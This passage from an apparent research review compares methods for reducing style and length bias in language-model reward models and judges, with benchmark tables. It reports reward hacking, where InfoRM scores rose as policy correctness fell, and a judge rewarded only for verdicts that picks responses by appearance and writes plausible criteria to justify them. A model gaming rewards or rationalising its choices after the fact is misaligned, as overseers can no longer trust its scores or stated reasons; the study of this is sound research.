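| That task alone | 56.7 | 54.3 | 58.1 |
| That task and one other | 53.3 to 54.2 | 52.5 to 52.6 | 55.6 to 56.4 |
| All three tasks | 52.0 | 51.5 | 54.8 |

Accuracy fell with each dataset added, although the model still trained on all of the task's own pairs. Pooling all three removed between 41 and 70 percent of the advantage over guessing. But even the single-task models barely beat guessing, so the result may not hold for stronger models.

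HelpSteer3 gives the opposite result. Wang and colleagues trained 70B reward models on single domains and on all four together. The table compares them on the benchmark sections closest to each domain.

| Test | Matching domain alone | All four domains |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench chat | 71.9 (General) | 73.6 |
| RM-Bench mathematics | 79.9 (STEM) | 82.7 |
| RM-Bench code | 65.5 (Code) | 66.1 |
| JudgeBench mathematics | 75.0 (STEM) | 82.1 |

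Pooling helped on all of these tests, but the pooled model also had two to eight times as many pairs. More data did not always help, since the 4,918 STEM pairs alone gave an RM-Bench average of 78.4 percent and all 40,476 gave 78.5 percent.

None of these studies separates the effect of the number of tasks from the effect of the amount of data. That would require two series of models, one that spreads a fixed total of pairs over more tasks, and one that adds tasks while keeping the number of pairs per task fixed.

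In HelpSteer3, the training domain had a large effect on how much a reward model relied on style. The Code model scored 94.0 percent on RM-Bench when style favoured the right answer and 52.2 percent when it favoured the wrong one. The Multilingual model scored 86.5 and 80.0 percent in the same two cases. Training on one domain can therefore strengthen or weaken a model's reliance on style.

The effect of pooling may also depend on how a model produces its score. Adding the Multilingual pairs to the other three domains lowered an ordinary reward model's JudgeBench accuracy from 73.7 to 68.9 percent. The same addition raised the accuracy of a generative reward model, which writes a critique before scoring, from 73.4 to 75.1 percent. Wang and colleagues think generative models adapt better to what counts as a good response in each domain. However, they built the generative and ordinary reward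 models on different language models, so the critique may not be the cause of the difference.

Pooling domains can also hurt generative reward models. In *RM-OPD* (2026), extending reinforcement learning from mathematics to code and safety cut accuracy on mathematics by 2.96 points, leaving it below that of a model trained on mathematics alone. The researchers then trained a specialist for each domain and had one model learn from all of them. That model outperformed the specialists on safety and on the overall average. A single network can evidently learn the criteria for several domains, so at least part of the earlier loss came from the training method.

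Some of this interference may have nothing to do with style, since updates for one task can disturb what a network has learned for another. A specialist's advantage is therefore weak evidence that general preferences outweighed the task-specific signal. Interference also appears in policies. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports that policies trained on both mathematics and chat did worse than a mathematics-only policy, even when mathematics made up 90 percent of the mixture. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) reports similar gaps for a mixture of four domains. In *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), by contrast, training on several reasoning domains improved results on 16 of 30 competition mathematics problems and worsened them on 11.

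### Responses borrowed from other prompts

RRM keeps the pooled data but adds examples in which style cannot predict the label. Liu and colleagues built these examples from each record as follows:

1. Pick two other records at random. This gives six responses, two written for the record's prompt and four borrowed from other prompts.
2. Keep the original pair and its label.
3. Pair each of the prompt's own responses with each borrowed one, and label the prompt's own response as better, even if raters had rejected it. This gives eight pairs.
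4. Pair the borrowed responses with one another and label each pair a tie. This gives six more.

Suppose bold text appears in 30 percent of chosen responses and 10 percent of rejected ones. In the eight pairs from the third step, the winners and the losers are each half formerly chosen and half formerly rejected responses, so bold text appears in 20 percent of each. Across all nine pairs with a winner, it appears in 21.1 percent of winners and 18.9 percent of losers, so a model now gains almost nothing by guessing from bold text.

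The method would have generated almost 10 million additional pairs from the original 700,000, many of them too easy to be useful. Liu and colleagues therefore scored a random half of these with an ordinary reward model and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. The final training set had 2.4 million examples.

The added examples do not force a model to judge correctness. Consider a reward that depends on the task only through relevance:

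r(x, y) = g(y) if y is on topic for x, and 0 otherwise

If g is always positive, this reward ranks every on-topic response above every borrowed one and scores all borrowed responses equally, as the new labels require. It can still rank two on-topic responses by polish. Only training on the original pairs can correct this, and those pairs contain the same correlations as before.

In Liu and colleagues' study, RRM raised the average RewardBench score from 80.61 to 84.15 percent. Lu and colleagues later repeated the comparison, using RRM as a baseline for their prompt decoder, as did Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) for a method called Crome in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. The table gives the change in percentage points from ordinary training to RRM. All results use Gemma 2 9B. A pairwise model reads both responses together, while a Bradley-Terry model scores each separately.

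| Study | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, pairwise | −1.3 | +14.0 | +5.4 | −4.0 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, pairwise | −0.8 | +7.4 | −2.8 | +1.4 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, Bradley-Terry | −0.1 | +10.3 | +3.8 | +3.2 |
| Lu and colleagues, Bradley-Terry | +0.8 | +4.6 | −8.8 | +8.5 |

Only the gain on Chat Hard is consistent, and it also appeared with every other base model in the two later studies. Reasoning scores fell in Liu and colleagues' experiment, which they suggest is because style matters less in mathematics and code, but rose in the other three experiments. Safety scores also rose in some experiments and fell in others.

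Chat Hard is the category closest to what RRM trains a model to do. In many of its pairs, the wrong response answers a similar but different request, so a model that has learned to reject responses borrowed from other prompts should do well there. Such a model does use the prompt better, but the improvement is more in judging relevance than in judging correctness.

### How much of the gain came from length

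Liu and colleagues also trained policies with DPO on pairs labelled by each reward model. They compared RRM with ODIN, an earlier method that splits the score into a quality part and a length part and trains the quality part to be uncorrelated with length. The win rates are from AlpacaEval.

| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate | Average characters | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
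| Ordinary | 33.46% | 41.07% | 2,416 | 7.27 |
| ODIN | 48.29% | 37.13% | 1,559 | 8.39 |
| RRM | 52.49% | 43.31% | 1,723 | 8.31 |

ODIN corrects only for length, yet it achieved 78 percent of RRM's gain in length-controlled win rate and scored slightly higher on MT-Bench, where a language model grades conversations. Most of the improvement in the policy may therefore come from correcting for length alone. RRM also did better on ordinary win rate, which rose even though its answers were much shorter, while ODIN's fell.

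The tied examples contributed little. Without them, the length-controlled win rate was 51.73 percent. RRM was also less sensitive to a planted cue. Liu and colleagues added the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen responses in training. When they later added it to random candidates, best-of-n chose responses with this opening less often with RRM than with an ordinary reward model.

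### Pairs that differ in correctness

Srivastava and colleagues designed Crome to teach what makes an answer good as well as what to ignore. For each question, Gemini 2.0 Flash listed qualities that should determine the ranking, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrote answers to improve or worsen one quality at a time, and each rewrite formed a labelled pair with its original. The team also showed pairs of answers under an unrelated question and trained the reward model to treat them as ties, with the loss

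tie loss = −½ [log σ(Δr) + log σ(−Δr)]

This loss is smallest when the reward gap Δr is 0, and grows as the gap widens in either direction. It penalises a model that gives a fixed bonus for length or headings under every prompt on all such pairs.

| Reward model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 | 81.2 |
| RRM | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 | 82.5 |
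| Crome | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 | 87.8 |

Among pairwise models on RewardBench, Crome's advantage over RRM was in safety and reasoning, where relevance is least likely to determine the ranking. With Bradley-Terry models, Crome again beat RRM in both categories but scored 3.3 points lower on Chat Hard. This fits the view that borrowed responses teach relevance, while answers edited to contain errors teach a model to look for errors. Best-of-n selection with Crome also solved more GSM8K problems than selection with RRM, so the gain extends beyond ranking benchmark pairs.

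Part of the gain probably comes from Gemini's knowledge. When the weaker Gemma 3 27B wrote the pairs, Crome's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points. Srivastava and colleagues emphasise that a lead remained, but Gemma 3 27B is still larger than the reward model it helped train. Comparing Crome with a model trained on the same amount of new Gemini-labelled data, but without the controlled edits, would show how much the design adds.

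Lu and colleagues instead used the prompt decoder described earlier, which tries to reconstruct a prompt from a response. Its error, e, is lower when the response reflects the prompt more closely. They added it to the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) + k(e_chosen − e_rejected))

A pair produces a larger update when the chosen response reflects the prompt better, because the added term is then negative, and a smaller update when the rejected response does. In theory, the trained model gives the ordinary reward minus k times the error, which amounts to a bonus for staying close to the prompt. An answer that just repeats the question could also receive that bonus.

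With Gemma 2 9B, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.22 to 86.83 percent, compared with 85.93 percent for RRM. Accuracy rose by 7.0 points on Reasoning and 5.5 on Chat Hard, but fell by 1.5 on Safety. With the 2B model, RRM did better overall. Selected answers improved only slightly, with the length-controlled win rate in best-of-8 sampling rising from 48.31 to 49.94 percent.

Tests with rewritten answers show more clearly what changed. Lu and colleagues lengthened an answer without changing its content, then shortened it again. The ordinary reward model preferred the shorter version 24.6 percent of the time, compared with 48.0 percent for the new one. When one long answer drifted off topic and the other did not, the share of correct rankings rose from 50.0 to 64.2 percent. The decoder therefore reduced the preference for length and improved the ranking of answers by relevance, but Lu and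 colleagues acknowledge that it may reward on-topic answers that are false.

### Known answers after removing length

Tests with known answers can show whether policies improve in more than relevance and brevity. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), which describes an early method, trains two reward models together so that their combined score predicts the preference label. The main model has 7 billion parameters. The other has 560 million and reads text with random noise added, so it can learn little beyond length. Once the small model accounts for length, the large one improves the combined prediction less by learning it too. Only the large model scores responses after training.

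In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) address length inside the network. Their method, DIR, adds a small classifier that predicts which of two responses is longer from the difference between their activations. The reward model learns to predict the preference while making the classifier's task harder. Unlike a correlation penalty, the classifier can also detect nonlinear relationships.

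They used several reward models to train Llama 3.1 8B and tested the resulting policies on nine benchmarks. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Reward used in training | Average of nine | GSM8K (mathematics) | IFEval (instructions) | TriviaQA (facts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8 | 83.9 | 72.8 | 32.6 |
| Skywork reward model | 63.3 | 84.6 | 70.1 | 49.0 |
| Fixed penalty for length | 61.4 | 76.0 | 65.5 | 47.2 |
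| Two reward models trained together | 63.1 | 83.6 | 71.7 | 48.4 |
| DIR | 66.2 | 84.8 | 78.0 | 55.9 |

DIR raised the average by 2.9 points over the Skywork reward model, but 88 percent of that gain came from IFEval, TriviaQA and the reading test RACE. Accuracy on GSM8K hardly changed. Some of the gain on TriviaQA probably reflects the form of the answers, since an 8B model is unlikely to have learned so many new facts from 20,000 general prompts. The gain on IFEval is better evidence that DIR helps, because following instructions is part of the task.

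The reward model also kept much of its preference for length. The correlation between score and length on RM-Bench fell only from 0.53 to 0.47. Longer answers had not won more often in the training data, where chosen examples averaged 623 tokens and rejected ones 707.

Removing length crudely, as the fixed penalty does, can remove useful information. The penalty lowered accuracy on GSM8K by almost nine points, probably because a solution needs room for its steps. The loss was less clear with a second starting model, whose accuracy on GSM8K was higher after training with the penalty than before training.

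Removing biased examples can also lower accuracy. Li and colleagues repeated Zhang and colleagues' experiment with planted preferences for bold text and lists. Deleting the biased pairs brought both preferences close to 50 percent, but average accuracy across four RewardBench categories fell from 84 to 78 percent. DIR reduced the preferences almost as much and reached 89 percent accuracy. The planted pairs had identical content, so deleting them should not have removed any knowledge of the task. Variation between training runs may explain part of the drop and may have affected the other scores.

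### When the correction removes too much

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, a method that doesn't require naming any cue in advance. It splits the reward model's final activations into two sets of numbers and uses only one to compute the score. Training pushes the other set to be useless for predicting preferences, while the two sets together must still be enough to reconstruct the original activations.

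They tested it on mathematics, using pairs of solutions from a public collection. The table gives the percentage of problems that each trained policy solved. The familiar tests come from the same sources as the training data.

| Reward model | Familiar tests | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 66.9 | 80.0 |
| Ordinary | 67.8 | 83.1 |
| GoalRM | 72.5 | 88.5 |
| InfoRM | 48.0 | 49.9 |
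| CausalRM | 74.0 | 89.6 |

CausalRM's large advantage over the ordinary reward model can't be dismissed as a change in style, because only the final answer is scored. But GoalRM, which trains the reward model's representations to distinguish preferred from rejected responses, did nearly as well without separating cues from quality. The result is therefore clearer evidence for improving representations than for separating cues from quality in the way Yang and colleagues propose.

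InfoRM, which compresses the activations to keep only what predicts the preference, made the policy much worse. During training, InfoRM's scores kept rising while the policy's share of correct answers fell. The compression may have discarded information about correctness along with irrelevant detail. In Li and colleagues' tests, InfoRM left average accuracy almost unchanged, so the drop does not occur in every setting.

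The ordinary reward models in this experiment scored long solutions lower, whereas raters and reward models for conversation usually favour length. A correction that always subtracts points for long answers would therefore have made the length bias in mathematics worse. The length shortcut belongs partly to s(x, y) here, since its direction depends on the kind of task.

### Lower reliance on style and the resulting policy

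A model's RM-Bench score can rise when its style preference weakens, even if it recognizes errors no better than before. Suppose correct answers score an average of 0.65 standard deviations higher than incorrect ones and an elaborate style adds 0.64, roughly as in the six Llama models described earlier. The model would rank about 90 percent of pairs correctly when style helps, 74 percent when styles match and 50 percent when style misleads, for an average of 72 percent. Without the style bonus, it would rank 74 percent correctly in all three cases. The average would rise by more than two points, although the model would be no better at identifying the correct answer when styles match.

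Policies do not always improve when their reward models rely less on style. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B with two of their reward models, one trained on the Multilingual pairs and the other on the General, STEM and Code pairs, which are all in English.

| | English reward model | Multilingual reward model |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, style favours wrong answer | 71.1% | 80.0% |
| Policy on Arena-Hard (62.4 before training) | 87.0 | 69.8 |
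| Policy on WildBench coding (51.7 before training) | 62.0 | 54.7 |

The reward model that was less influenced by style produced the weaker policy. The benchmarks may reward style, since language models grade the answers. The English model was also trained on STEM and code comparisons, which are closer to many of the test questions. The comparison therefore cannot show that relying on style helps, but it does show that resistance to style poorly predicts a reward model's usefulness.

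### Criteria for the task at hand

A judge can also compare responses using criteria written for the particular request. In *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a language model first lists the differences between two responses and labels each one material or immaterial. It turns the material differences into criteria, judges both responses on each criterion, and picks a winner. Length and formatting count as immaterial unless the prompt asks for them.

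The team used this judge and several alternatives to choose pairs for DPO on Qwen2.5 7B.

| Source of the preferences | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 51.3 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Skywork, score only | 55.1 | 44.8 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM, score only | 50.8 | 37.6 | 38.1 |
| RLCF, checklists | 54.6 | 36.2 | 37.1 |
| RubricRM, written criteria | 52.9 | 47.0 | 41.3 |
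| RIGHTDIFF 8B | 56.4 | 47.1 | 42.5 |

Using written criteria did not always produce a better policy than using Skywork's scores, which matched RubricRM on average and beat the checklists on all three measures. RIGHTDIFF did best, but with length controlled it led Skywork by only about one point.

It had a clearer advantage as a judge on RM-Bench, scoring 76.1 percent, compared with 70.0 for RubricRM and 67.7 for ArmoRM. The comparison leaves out the strongest ordinary reward models. Wang and colleagues' Multilingual model reached 82.4 percent by outputting only a score, although it is almost nine times as large.

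The judge that writes the criteria can reintroduce the influence of style. Chen and colleagues first trained their judge on examples, then used reinforcement learning to produce two versions. One earned a reward for every correct verdict, while the other also had to identify differences that matched reference evidence. The last column gives the rate of correct verdicts reached without evidence that matched the reference.

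| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Correct without matching evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 84.2% | 73.5% | 11.5% |
| Reward for verdict only | 85.4% | 71.8% | 21.6% |
| Reward for verdict and evidence | 86.1% | 76.1% | 5.1% |

Rewarding a judge only for its verdict raised its accuracy on RewardBench but lowered it on RM-Bench, where style often favors the wrong response. The judge could choose a response for its appearance and then write plausible criteria to justify the choice. On pairs from HelpSteer3, the same training raised the judge's accuracy from 74.5 to 75.1 percent but lowered the share of reference reasons it recovered from 68.3 to 54.1 percent. In many of these cases the criteria would look sensible and the verdict would be correct, so neither is enough to show that the judge based its choice on the task.

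One weakness of the evidence measure is that a language model wrote the reference reasons, and the better-scoring judge had been trained to match reasons of this kind. The RM-Bench result is more independent. Telling the judge to treat formatting as unimportant assumes an answer to part of the question, and could make the judge undervalue a clear layout where readers need one.

A reward based on tests or known answers does not depend on a judge's taste at all. Chen and colleagues did not include such rewards in their comparison, but Wen and colleagues' policies became more accurate when trained on true correctness. But these checks measure only part of what people want, since a program can pass every test and still lack the comments and coding style that HelpSteer3's raters were told to look for.
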